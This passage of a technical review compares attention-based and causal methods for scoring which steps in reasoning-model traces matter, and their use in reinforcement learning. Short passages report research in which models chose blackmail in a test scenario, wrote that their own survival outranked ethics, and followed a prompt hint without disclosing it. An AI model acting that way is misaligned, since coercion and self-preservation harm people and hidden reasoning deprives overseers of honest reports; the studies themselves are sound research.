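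The strongest sinks can't produce the maximum in this way, because they are in the prompt and the FCI matrix has columns only for the response. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found three such tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: the first token and two from the chat template (the fixed markup around the user's message). These tokens still take attention away from the response.

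Wong and colleagues also found "secondary" sinks inside the reasoning trace. In this model, they behave like ordinary tokens until layer 22 and then attract extra attention for 2 to 22 layers. They are often line breaks, spaces or single digits. Wong and colleagues measure a sink's strength by averaging the attention it receives from later tokens, which is almost the same calculation that Bogdan and colleagues use to find important sentences. You therefore can't tell a sink from an influential step by a high average alone.

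How much this matters depends on the model. Wong and colleagues ran the same 30 traces through many models and counted the secondary sinks.

| Model | Secondary sinks in 30 traces | Role in work on attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | Disruption test of FCI |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,284 | Training with FCI |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75 | Main study of receiver heads |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | Second model for receiver heads |
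| Qwen3-4B-Base | 86 | Analysis of FAI |

The 14-billion-parameter model has only two or three of these sinks per trace, too few to explain most of its attention peaks. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 43 per trace, so anyone using FCI with it should check whether high-scoring steps contain a sink. These counts may miss weaker sinks because they include only tokens whose internal vectors point in almost the same direction as the first token's.

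*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that ordinary boundary tokens also attract extra attention, 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as content tokens. One boundary token with 1.5 times the attention of a content token raises the average attention per token by 12.5% in a four-token step, but by less than 2% in a 30-token step.

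One remedy is to leave such tokens out before pooling. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that the sinks in a translation model were language tags and punctuation, which are easy to filter out. In a reasoning trace, some of the sinks are digits, and removing every "1" would also remove parts of the calculation. Delimiters may also be useful in themselves. *Think in Sentences* (2026) describes models trained with a special marker between sentences. The marker drew much more attention than periods or line breaks, which the paper interprets as the model using it as a signpost.

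Sinks can also distort the experiments used to validate a score. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* notes that removing sinks can severely harm models that write one token at a time. A step that contains a sink could therefore have a high score, and hiding it could do great damage, even if its content is useless. This matters less for the FCI disruption test, since Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in the model it used.

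### Large weights on small vectors

Because a large weight on a short value vector adds little, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector:

contribution of token s to token t = ‖A(t, s) × f(s)‖

Here f(s) is the value vector of token s multiplied by the head's final learned matrix, and the double bars mean the length of a vector.

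The researchers applied this measure to BERT, an earlier language model. Separator tokens, periods and commas received large weights but contributed little. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Weight and length largely canceled out for separators, so the correction matters much more for them than for ordinary words.

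Wong and colleagues found that the value vectors of secondary sinks also become shorter than average once they turn into sinks. Suppose that in the example's sink head, the value vectors for step 1 have length 0.1, while all other value vectors in the model have length 1. The head's sum for step 1 then falls from 0.80 to 0.08, and step 3 ranks first again with 0.56.

FCI, receiver-head scores and FAI all use only the attention weights. Correcting for the length of the value vectors would take little extra computation, because the same pass through the model produces them. This correction would still leave out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector is short but also points in an unusual direction, so even a sink may add something. A vector's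 length also doesn't show whether later layers use it.

### Information that arrives through other steps

After the first layer, a token's vector contains information from other tokens. When a head in layer 36 attends to step 30, it may be retrieving information that originally came from step 12, but the attention weight counts only toward step 30.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this mixing in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They compared the vectors for common words such as "so", "the" and "is" across different kinds of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction. The vectors for each word looked much the same across these kinds of step in the early layers, but differed between them by the middle layers. This supports the idea that a phrase like "Let me compute that" can carry information beyond its words.

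Attention weights can also understate the influence of a step that acts through an intermediary. In *Visual Thoughts* (2025), a model that reasons about images first wrote text that captured the relevant visual information, then drew on that text in its later reasoning. Blocking the flow of information from the image had no effect on the answer, but blocking access to the intermediate text before layer 19 often prevented the correct answer. The image would seem hardly to matter if we measured only direct attention to it, even though it was the source of the visual information.

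Attention rollout is a technique for tracing such chains through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the token's own vector (which each layer carries forward), and multiplies the resulting tables together.

For example, a two-layer model might process three steps, A, B and C. In the first layer, B gives 0.6 of its attention to A and 0.4 to itself, while C attends only to itself. Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 to each step's weight on itself, so B consists of 0.3 from A and 0.7 from B. In the second layer, C gives 0.8 of its attention to B and 0.2 to itself, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after the same adjustment. Rollout then attributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of C to A, although C never attended to A directly.

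Rollout has the same problem with value vectors as FCI. It also misses influence that passes through the generated words, which matters in long traces. When a model uses an early result to choose its next word, that word becomes part of the text, and later steps can attend to it. But in a single pass over the finished trace, no attention weight connects the model's prediction of a word to the word itself.

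### Tracing paths to the answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows chains of influence from token to token instead of from layer to layer. Its method, FlowTracer, treats the text as a network in which each token passes influence to the later tokens that attend to it. Each link's strength is the attention weight, averaged over heads and middle layers.

Adding up flow through this raw network would be misleading, because much of it goes to text that the model later abandons. FlowTracer therefore works backward from the answer and calculates how much influence from each token can reach it:

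reach(i) = sum over later tokens k of W(i, k) × reach(k)

W(i, k) is the weight that token k gives to token i, and tokens in the answer start with a reach of 1. FlowTracer divides each token's outgoing influence in proportion to W(i, k) × reach(k), so tokens with no path to the answer receive nothing. It then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and records how much passes through each token.

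Suppose a trace has two main steps, A and B, followed by a check that the model abandons. Treating each step as a single token:

| Step | Attends to | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | B (0.5) | 1 |
| Abandoned check | A (0.8) | 0 |
| B | Question (0.4), A (0.1) | 0.5 |
| A | Question (0.6) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The question's reach is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, of which 0.03 passes through A. A therefore carries 13% of the flow, and B carries all of it because A's share also passes through B. Adding up direct attention reverses the ranking, with 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B.

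Dong and colleagues tested the method on grade-school math problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model write its response again.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

These differences are large, but the test did not include a group chosen by direct attention, so it doesn't show that following whole paths finds more important tokens than direct attention does. The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Dong and colleagues interpret them as hubs that collect information and pass it on. Some could instead be sinks, since blocking a sink can also damage the output. Measuring these tokens' value vectors would be a simple check.

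FlowTracer also needs a clearly marked answer, and the researchers expect its attention network to become noisier in very long texts. They claim only that attention provides a usable map of connections between tokens, not that it fully explains a model's reasoning.

### Steps the model would have written anyway

Later text may draw heavily on a step that the model could easily have done without, because models often bring back an idea after it is removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with such cases, where different routes would lead to the same later sentence.

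Suppose 80% of continuations reach the right answer when an idea is in the trace, and 30% do when it is absent throughout. If the model brings the idea back in 90% of continuations after the original sentence is replaced once, accuracy falls only to 75%. The sentence then appears to affect accuracy by 5 percentage points, although removing the idea entirely would lower it by 50.

Macar and colleagues found this kind of masking in a test scenario where models could resort to blackmail. All the sentence types appeared about equally important when they replaced each sentence once, but planning sentences stood out when they kept resampling until the replaced sentence's idea no longer reappeared. One such planning sentence proposed emailing an executive with a threat to expose an affair.

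A high attention score can still be right in these cases, because the model may well have used the sentence when it generated the later text in that particular trace. The score is misleading when someone takes it as a prediction of what would happen without the sentence.

### Influence inside the gap

FCI excludes attention from the next three steps, so it misses any step that influences only those steps. The masking experiment by Jeong and colleagues suggests that this local influence is substantial. They divided traces from three models into chunks by type of operation, such as recalling a fact or doing arithmetic. They then blocked the first token of a chunk from attending to the 30 tokens before it, which is about one sentence in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

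Blocking the preceding text made the token's internal vector less typical of the operation about to begin. Blocking the whole preceding chunk had a smaller effect, and blocking a random earlier block generally had an even smaller one. The exception was recalling a fact, where blocking a random earlier block had a relatively large effect, perhaps because a formula can depend on something much earlier in the problem.

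Jeong and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of these effects directly, because the blocked spans had different lengths and the comparisons used different examples. The experiment also measures how the model represents the next operation's type, not whether the model reaches the right answer. Unsurprisingly, the sentence just before a calculation helps indicate that a calculation is coming.

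There is also a good argument for the gap. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* compared correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts, using attention weighted by gradients. In the early layers, incorrect traces depended mostly on the current step and its neighbors, while correct ones stayed connected to the question and several earlier steps. Long-range connections may therefore be a better sign of sound reasoning, even if local ones have more effect on the next few words. FCI would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported a separate score for attention within the gap.

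### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention weights predate reasoning models. Early researchers often plotted the weights and found patterns that made linguistic sense, such as heads linking a verb to its object. Many treated these plots as explanations of what a model was doing.

In 2019, papers by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith challenged the use of attention weights as a measure of importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts their finding that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Attention also agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and removing heavily attended words often changed little.

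Wiegreffe and Pinter responded the same year. Kadem and Zheng credit them with separating two meanings of "explanation." An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. An attention pattern can have either property without the other. The existence of alternative weights that produce the same output also doesn't prove that the actual weights had no effect.

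Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention provides a partial but valuable signal, which researchers should test by intervening in the model. That seems fair for reasoning traces too. The 2019 criticisms are a good reason not to accept FCI just because its examples look sensible, but they don't show how well it works on long traces.

### A model of elliptic curves

Attention weights can accurately reflect a general pattern but be misleading about the details, as a recent example shows. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is a type of equation studied in number theory, and its rank describes how many independent infinite families of rational solutions it has. The models took as input a sequence of 128 numbers calculated from the curve and were about 99%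 accurate.

The numbers at prime positions (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) determine all the others. In the first layer, 198 of 200 heads across 50 trained models attended more to prime positions than to the rest. Konda measured causal effect in one representative model by copying the internal vector at one position from its run on a rank-0 curve into its run on a rank-1 curve. An effect of 1 would mean that this change alone made the output match that of the rank-0 curve.

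| Position | Attention in one first-layer head | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.101 | Below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 31 | Below 0.01 | 0.034 |

Position 31 had the largest causal effect but almost no attention in this head. Position 11 had the most attention and wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Three non-prime positions were in that top ten despite receiving negligible attention.

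The table lists attention from only one head, and all the effects are small, so the exact order may not mean much. The model is also a tiny classifier, not a language model writing out its reasoning. But something similar could happen in reasoning traces, where receiver heads could correctly give more attention to planning sentences as a group and still be poor at identifying which plan mattered.

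### What an accurate score would leave out

Even if FCI measured influence perfectly, it wouldn't show whether a step is correct. In the 66666 trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the wrong first answer of 20 is influential because the model spends so long resolving its conflict with 19.

The internal signs of a step's type also change little when the step contains an error. Jeong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize types of operation from the model's internal vectors. Given one step of the target type and one of another type, it ranked the target type higher about 97% of the time for steps without factual errors and 96% for steps with them. A score that mainly reflects the type of step, such as planning or checking, would probably miss most errors.

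FCI also doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. Attention weights are never negative, so a plan that leads to the right answer and one that misleads the model can have the same score. Liu and colleagues branch at the earliest high-FCI steps because a misleading start can send the whole response in the wrong direction.

Finally, the score doesn't show whether the written reasoning includes what determined the answer. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the opening part of each trace, and had the model finish it 100 times.

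The model chose the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the original trace. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Across the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model reconsider less. FCI would be poorly suited to detecting this because the hint is in the prompt, which is outside the matrix, its effect is spread over many steps, and doubts the model didn't write have no score.

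A step can also get a high attention score but have little influence, as when a model writes down a reason that has little to do with its decision. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. Macar and colleagues found that removing such statements had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Later steps could still attend to these statements, for instance when repeating them as a justification, which would give them high scores.

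## Gradients, probes and causal models as alternatives

An attention weight has no sign, and it doesn't show what the model did with the information it retrieved. Three studies from 2026 instead rank steps using gradients and internal activations, the removal of one step at a time, and changes in the chance of reaching an answer. Most of these methods take more computation than FCI, and one takes thousands of times as much.

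### Gradients between steps

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the researchers add up the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a later step j. They then take the gradient of this total with respect to the input vectors of an earlier step i:

influence(i, j) = ‖∂(total probability of the tokens in step j) / ∂(input vectors of step i)‖

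The double bars again mean length, so the influence is never negative and doesn't show whether step i makes step j more or less likely. One backward pass, from the network's output to its input, gives the influence of every earlier step on a single later step.

Unlike attention weights, gradients account for the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the paths through intermediate tokens. However, they are computed with the text of the trace held fixed, so they miss any influence a step has by changing what the model writes next.

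A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be misleading when the model is nearly certain. Suppose an earlier step raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.99. On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the underlying score rises from 0 to 4.6. Deleting the step would lower the probability by 0.49. But the curve's slope at 0.99 is only about 0.01, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 4.6 × 0.01, or about 0.05.

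### The smallest set of steps that still gives the answer

The researchers used these gradients to look for a core set, the smallest group of steps from which the model still reaches the right answer. They kept only problems that the model could not reliably solve without reasoning. They also deleted steps that simply stated the answer and cut each trace at the point where the model could already give the answer.

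The search starts from the last remaining step and adds the steps with the most influence on it, then the steps with the most influence on those, and so on. It then tries deleting the selected steps one by one, starting with the least influential, and leaves out only those the model can do without.

For comparison, the researchers also deleted steps in random order and in an order that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after reading the trace. The table gives the range of average core-set sizes across five models, as a percentage of the shortened trace.

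| Order of deletion | HARP (competition problems) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| By gradient influence | 23.0–28.1% | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 24.1–32.1% | 21.8–33.4% |
| By Gemini's judgment | 31.7–41.4% | 31.4–42.5% |

Gradients gave a smaller core set than random deletion in nine of ten comparisons, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. In the tenth, OLMo-3-7B on HARP, random deletion did better. Most of the reduction therefore comes from trying deletions and checking the answer, and the gradient ranking adds a little. (It also saves time, because random deletion has to consider every step.)

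Correcting for near-certainty with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between a neutral baseline and the actual input, made little difference. It reduced the average core set for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500 from 27.8% to 26.1%. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effects of ablating tokens in two other models. The correlation was lower when the researchers included every token, which they attribute mainly to noise among the many low-scoring tokens. Correlations between attention and causal effects over a whole trace may be low for the same reason.

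The researchers also changed a single step and left the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected the model's ability to reach the answer. This is another reason to suspect that the method of hiding caused much of the damage in FCI's disruption test, although the problems in that test were harder.

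### Predicting importance before the later steps exist

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the vectors inside its layers. The researchers trained probes to tell core steps from steps that the search discarded in its first stage. For each step, the probe receives the activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens.

The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting a step's activations, so the model represents something about a step's importance before it has written the steps that will use it. FCI, by contrast, can't score a step until the model has written at least four more.

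Context matters a lot, since probe accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when the model processed each step without the question or the earlier reasoning. The words of a step can be a poor guide to whether it is removable. For GPT-OSS-20B, the search labeled "Let's analyze." removable and "Let's compute vectors." essential, and the probe classified both correctly. The second resembles "Let me compute that," one of the high-FCI steps in the trace about multiples of 55, so a phrase with no numbers in it can apparently be hard to remove.

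Because gradients helped to choose the labels, a probe might just be recovering the gradients from the activations. The researchers therefore trained new probes on labels from random deletion, and these probes were still right 75% to 83% of the time.

The accuracy figures probably overstate the probes' performance in other ways. The researchers left out steps of intermediate importance, which would be the hardest to classify. They also reported each probe's best result during training. They appear to have split the data by step, which could put steps from the same trace in both the training and test sets.

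Once trained, a probe, like FCI, needs only one forward pass per trace. But it takes a lot of work to label the training data, which had 726 to 2,430 usable HARP traces per model. Probes also transfer poorly between models. Mapping one model's activations onto another's and reusing the probe gave an accuracy of only 50% to 70%.

### Removing one step at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduces AttriCoT, which needs the token probabilities of a finished trace but no access to the model's internals. It divides the question and the response into parts, removes each part in turn, and runs the model over the rest. For each part after the removed one, it records the average log probability per token, which is closer to zero when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

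AttriCoT then fits a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each part depends on earlier ones:

log probability of part t = constant + sum over earlier parts s of β(s, t) × present(s)

Here present(s) is 1 if part s is in the text and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient β(s, t) is the influence of s on t, and it can be positive or negative.

Suppose a step has an average log probability of −0.2 in the full trace, −0.9 without step A, and −0.1 without step B. Subtracting each of the last two values from the first gives coefficients of 0.7 for A and −0.1 for B, so A made the step more likely and B made it slightly less likely. The standard version of AttriCoT removes one part at a time, which gives exactly enough measurements to determine the equations, so the causal model adds nothing to these differences.

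The equations could add information when researchers remove several parts at once, because steps can replace each other. If two steps state the same number, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both lowers the log probability by 1.2. Single removals would then give both steps a coefficient of zero. A second version of AttriCoT therefore also removes pairs, which takes twice the computation, but its scores were barely better. A linear equation can't fully describe a case where either of two steps is enough.

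The researchers tested each ranking by removing the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text before a given step, and measuring how far the step's log probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on grade-school problems, where a larger area means a better ranking. It covers the two models in which Bogdan and colleagues studied receiver heads.

| Ranking method | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
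|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 216.7 | 231.0 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 218.6 | 232.4 |
| Removal scored by KL divergence | 181.8 | 195.6 |
| Best prompted language model | 153.5 | 135.8 |
| Removing attention in one layer | 111.4 | 107.1 |

The method in the third row is adapted from the suppression method of Bogdan and colleagues. It removes parts of the text and measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT beat it in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and was slightly behind in the other. But AttriCoT had an advantage because it ranks parts by the fall in log probability, which is also what the test measures. A test based on final answers might have given a smaller gap.

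### How influence falls with distance

In all four models, AttriCoT's scores fall quickly over the first few steps of distance and then level off into a long tail. AttriCoT's steps are mostly blocks of text between blank lines, as FCI's are, so FCI's usual gap of four leaves out the distances at which one step affects another most. The long tail is a reason to count distant steps too, since a long trace has so many of them.

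The study also shows the proximity effect that can raise the receiver-head scores of late sentences. For three of the four models, a step's average influence on later text rose steeply near the end of the trace on most datasets. The researchers think this is an artifact. If a step's total influence levels off at 1, its average is 0.01 when 100 steps follow it and 0.20 when five do. When they gave nearby steps more weight, the middle of the curve became roughly flat.

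AttriCoT also scores the question, which FCI leaves out. Reliance on the question started high, fell, and usually rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through the response. The researchers suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question.

### Importance as a change in the chance of success

Du and colleagues measure importance by a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

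advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

"Success" can mean reaching the correct answer or reaching the original trace's answer. The researchers mainly use the second, because they want to explain what the model did. Both advantage and counterfactual importance include effects that pass through later text, since the model writes a new continuation each time, but only advantage has a sign.

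KL divergence can also be large when the probability of the answer of interest hasn't changed. Suppose the chances of answering 19, 20 and 21 are 60%, 35% and 5% before a step, and 60%, 5% and 35% after it. If the trace ended in 19, the step's advantage is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.58, larger than in the earlier example where the chance of answering 19 doubled.

A necessary step can have zero advantage too. If the model would always work out a certain sum correctly, writing the sum down doesn't change the expected result. Du and colleagues show that a step's advantage over all other possible next steps is its ordinary advantage divided by the chance that the model writes something else. For a step that the model writes 90% of the time, an advantage of 5 percentage points becomes 50. They did not measure this version because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different.

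Consequential steps, those that clearly shifted the chance by more than 10 points, made up only 1.8% of steps for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning mode off and about 0.5% with it on. At the higher rate, a trace of 144 steps would contain two or three. The top fifth by FCI would contain 29 steps, so at least 26 of them would not be consequential. The true number of influential steps may be somewhat higher, because the method discards jumps that it can't attribute to a single step.

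Some traces have no consequential steps. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the writers of 100 online posts were in the wrong. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses. When the prompt said that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%. FCI would still produce a top fifth of steps for each response, because it only ranks steps against each other.

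### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

These measures would be less necessary if readers could recognize important steps from the text. Du and colleagues tested this with language models, not people, as readers. Each model saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers scored the judges by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every consequential step ranks above every inconsequential one. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the labels come from noisy samples, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test problems.

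Training the readers on measured values helped, mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained readers scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong responses may be easier because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer. The steps that lead to a correct solution are harder to recognize and arguably more interesting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. It was right at most 60% of the time when asked whether a step could be removed, and deleting steps in its order left larger core sets than deleting them in random order.

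The text must contain clues to removability, even if a prompted judge can't use them. The same study gave one model's traces to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted the labels about as well as a probe on the original model, although the second model had seen only the text. Advantage may be harder to recover from the text, since it depends on what a particular model would otherwise have written.

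### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in the set that Bogdan and colleagues studied. It assumes a three-sentence question for AttriCoT.

| Method | Access needed | Computation | Effect measured | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | Attention weights | 1 forward pass | None directly | No |
| Activation probe | Activations | 1 forward pass, after training | Predicted removability | No |
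| Gradient influence | Gradients | 1 forward and 143 backward passes | Direct | No |
| Attention suppression | Attention | 145 forward passes | Direct | No |
| AttriCoT | Token probabilities | 148 forward passes | Direct | Yes |
| Advantage | Text only | About 7,200 continuations | Total | Yes |
| Counterfactual importance | Text only | About 14,400 continuations | Total | No |

"Direct" here means the later text stays fixed. Information can still travel through the internal vectors of the tokens in between, so even these methods include some indirect influence.

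Token counts show the gap more clearly. One forward pass over an average trace processes 4,208 tokens, so 148 passes process about 0.6 million. If each continuation is on average half as long as the trace, measuring advantage requires generating about 15 million tokens, and measuring counterfactual importance requires about 30 million. Generating a token also takes longer than processing one in a forward pass over finished text.

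For many purposes, the methods in the middle of the table seem to give the most useful results for the compute they need. AttriCoT takes about 150 times as much compute as an attention score but only a small fraction of what resampling takes. It also tests what happens when a step is missing and shows the direction of the effect. Its main weakness is that it measures how predictable the existing text is, which may have little to do with whether the model reaches the right answer.

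### Direct comparisons with attention

The bottom row of the AttriCoT results is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The method in that row sets the attention to a part of the text to zero in every head of one layer, then estimates the effect on later tokens with a shortcut through the rest of the network. Its scores were 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's across the four models, even though each model's score came from the best of the five layers tried.

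This is weak evidence against FCI. The method changes the attention in one layer, while FCI reads the weights in all of them, and the shortcut skips most of the later layers. The results also don't include a random ranking, so they don't show how much better than chance the attention method was.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* includes no attention baseline, and Du and colleagues didn't test attention scores either. The best evidence on how attention relates to causal measures still comes from Bogdan and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.22 between receiver-head attention and the effects of resampling. Their result doesn't cover FCI.

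A better comparison would now be fairly easy, because Du and colleagues have released their continuations, which took the most compute to produce. Researchers could run the same Qwen3 models once over each trace to get the FCI of every step, then count how many consequential steps fall in the top fifth by FCI. They would need to compare steps at similar positions, since FCI tends to be higher for early ones. The same traces could also show whether FCI finds consequential steps that the trained readers miss.

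## Using the scores to train models and shorten reasoning

Attention scores have mostly been used in training. When they only guide which parts of a trace a training method focuses on, they can be wrong fairly often and still help, so their weak correlations with causal measures matter less here than in the analysis of a single trace.

The usual starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, and a program checks the results. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how important its step was.

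### Branching at high-FCI steps

Liu and colleagues designed FCI for AttnRL, a method that measures credit separately for different stretches of an answer. It builds on TreeRL, which restarts answers at the tokens where the model was most uncertain. AttnRL works as follows:

1. The model writes six answers to a problem.
2. One forward pass over each answer gives the FCI of every step.
3. AttnRL keeps the 20% of steps with the highest FCI and selects the two earliest of these.
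4. The model writes two new continuations from each selected step.
5. A program checks all the final answers. The value of a branch point is the share of correct answers among those that pass through it.

Branching from all six original answers would add 24 continuations, for a total of 30 answers. AttnRL branches from all six only if every original answer failed, from four if half succeeded, and from two if all succeeded.

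The advantage of a stretch of text depends on the value V at its end:

advantage = [(V − V at the start of the problem) + (V − V at the previous branch point)] / √n

Here n is the number of complete answers that pass through that end point. Suppose 40% of all the answers to a problem are correct, including one of the originals. Both continuations from that original's first branch point fail, and both from its second succeed.

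| Stretch of the original answer | n | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first branch point | 5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| First to second branch point | 3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Second branch point to end | 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Before the division by √n, the middle stretch has the largest advantage (1.0), because the continuations without it failed. Stretches that several answers share would otherwise dominate training, so the division reduces their credit.

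FCI affects only where the branches start. The credit itself comes from checked answers, so a badly chosen branch point mostly wastes computation.

The printed formula for selecting steps doesn't match this description. It keeps step k if k, the step's position in the answer, is at least the 0.2 quantile of the FCI scores. Positions are whole numbers and the published scores are below 0.2, so every step would pass and AttnRL would always branch at the first two. Replacing k with the step's score would not fully fix the formula, because a 0.2 quantile normally cuts off only the lowest 20%. The formula is probably a misprint, since the paper reports branching at the first two steps as a separate experiment with a different result.

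### Skipping easy problems

If every answer to a problem is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the first six answers were all correct, the continuations were all correct too in about 70% to 80% of cases. Liu and colleagues noticed that these uninformative problems tended to have low FCI. If the model solves a problem in every first attempt, AttnRL therefore averages FCI over all steps and answers, and skips the problem if this average is below the mean.

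Without this filter, the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.8 percentage points lower. The paper's discussion suggests that the version without the filter dropped all the easy problems. If so, the result shows that keeping some easy problems helps, but not that FCI is a good way to choose them. Average FCI also tends to rise with the number of steps, so the filter may mostly remove problems with short answers. Counting steps would then work about as well and wouldn't require attention weights.

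### How much FCI adds

Liu and colleagues trained two R1-Distill-Qwen models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| TreeRL | 55.1% | 66.9% |
| AttnRL | 57.2% | 68.7% |

The smaller model also did slightly better than DeepScaleR-Preview-1.5B (56.5%), which was trained for 1,750 steps, while AttnRL used 500. Training took 62.6 hours with AttnRL and 67.7 hours with TreeRL.

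Only part of the improvement came from FCI branching. On the smaller model, replacing TreeRL's branch points with high-FCI steps raised the average from 55.1% to 56.3%. The rest came from the changes in sampling, which also adjust the batch size so that every answer used in training has a nonzero advantage. As a result, AttnRL trained on 930 million useful tokens, compared with 275 million for TreeRL.

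Branching at the first two steps of every answer, without using attention, gave 55.4% accuracy. So about a quarter of the 1.2-point gain may come from branching early, and the other 0.9 points from branching at high-FCI steps. High-FCI branching did better than first-two-step branching on four benchmarks and worse on two. Most of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 35.6% to 39.1%, equivalent to solving about one more of its 30 problems.

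Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs or error bars. Reinforcement learning can give different results with different random seeds, so a difference of 0.9 points between single runs is weak evidence. The full method beats TreeRL by about 2 points in both models, which is more convincing, but that lead includes the effect of the changes in sampling.

### A good place to branch need not be an influential step

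Branching is most informative where the outcome is still uncertain. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, two continuations will have different outcomes half the time. At 90%, they will differ only 18% of the time. Liu and colleagues' sampling data fit this explanation. When they branched at high-FCI steps rather than at TreeRL's branch points, fewer problems had continuations that all succeeded, and fewer had continuations that all failed.

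This makes high-FCI steps useful for training, but it doesn't show that they caused the original answer. The outcome may be uncertain at "Let me compute that" because the model often makes mistakes in the calculation that follows. The paper's text also doesn't specify whether a continuation replaces the selected step or starts after it. If it starts after, all the continuations share that step, so differences between them can only come from later text.

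AttnRL probably doesn't depend on finding decisive steps. Du and colleagues found that only about 0.5% of steps clearly shifted the outcome when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length. At that rate, a 36-step answer has about a one-in-six chance of containing at least one such step, but AttnRL selects two steps in every answer it expands.

Position could still explain part of the remaining gain, because the first two high-FCI steps come later than the first two steps of an answer. In the trace about multiples of 55, the earliest steps the researchers label as high-scoring are the third block, which starts the search for the smallest and largest multiples, and the formula "Number of terms =", which comes after the model has found both. Restarting from the formula keeps the early work and tests the rest, while restarting from the first step is almost the same as answering from scratch. To separate the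 effect of FCI from that of position, the researchers could branch at random steps drawn from the same positions as the high-FCI ones.

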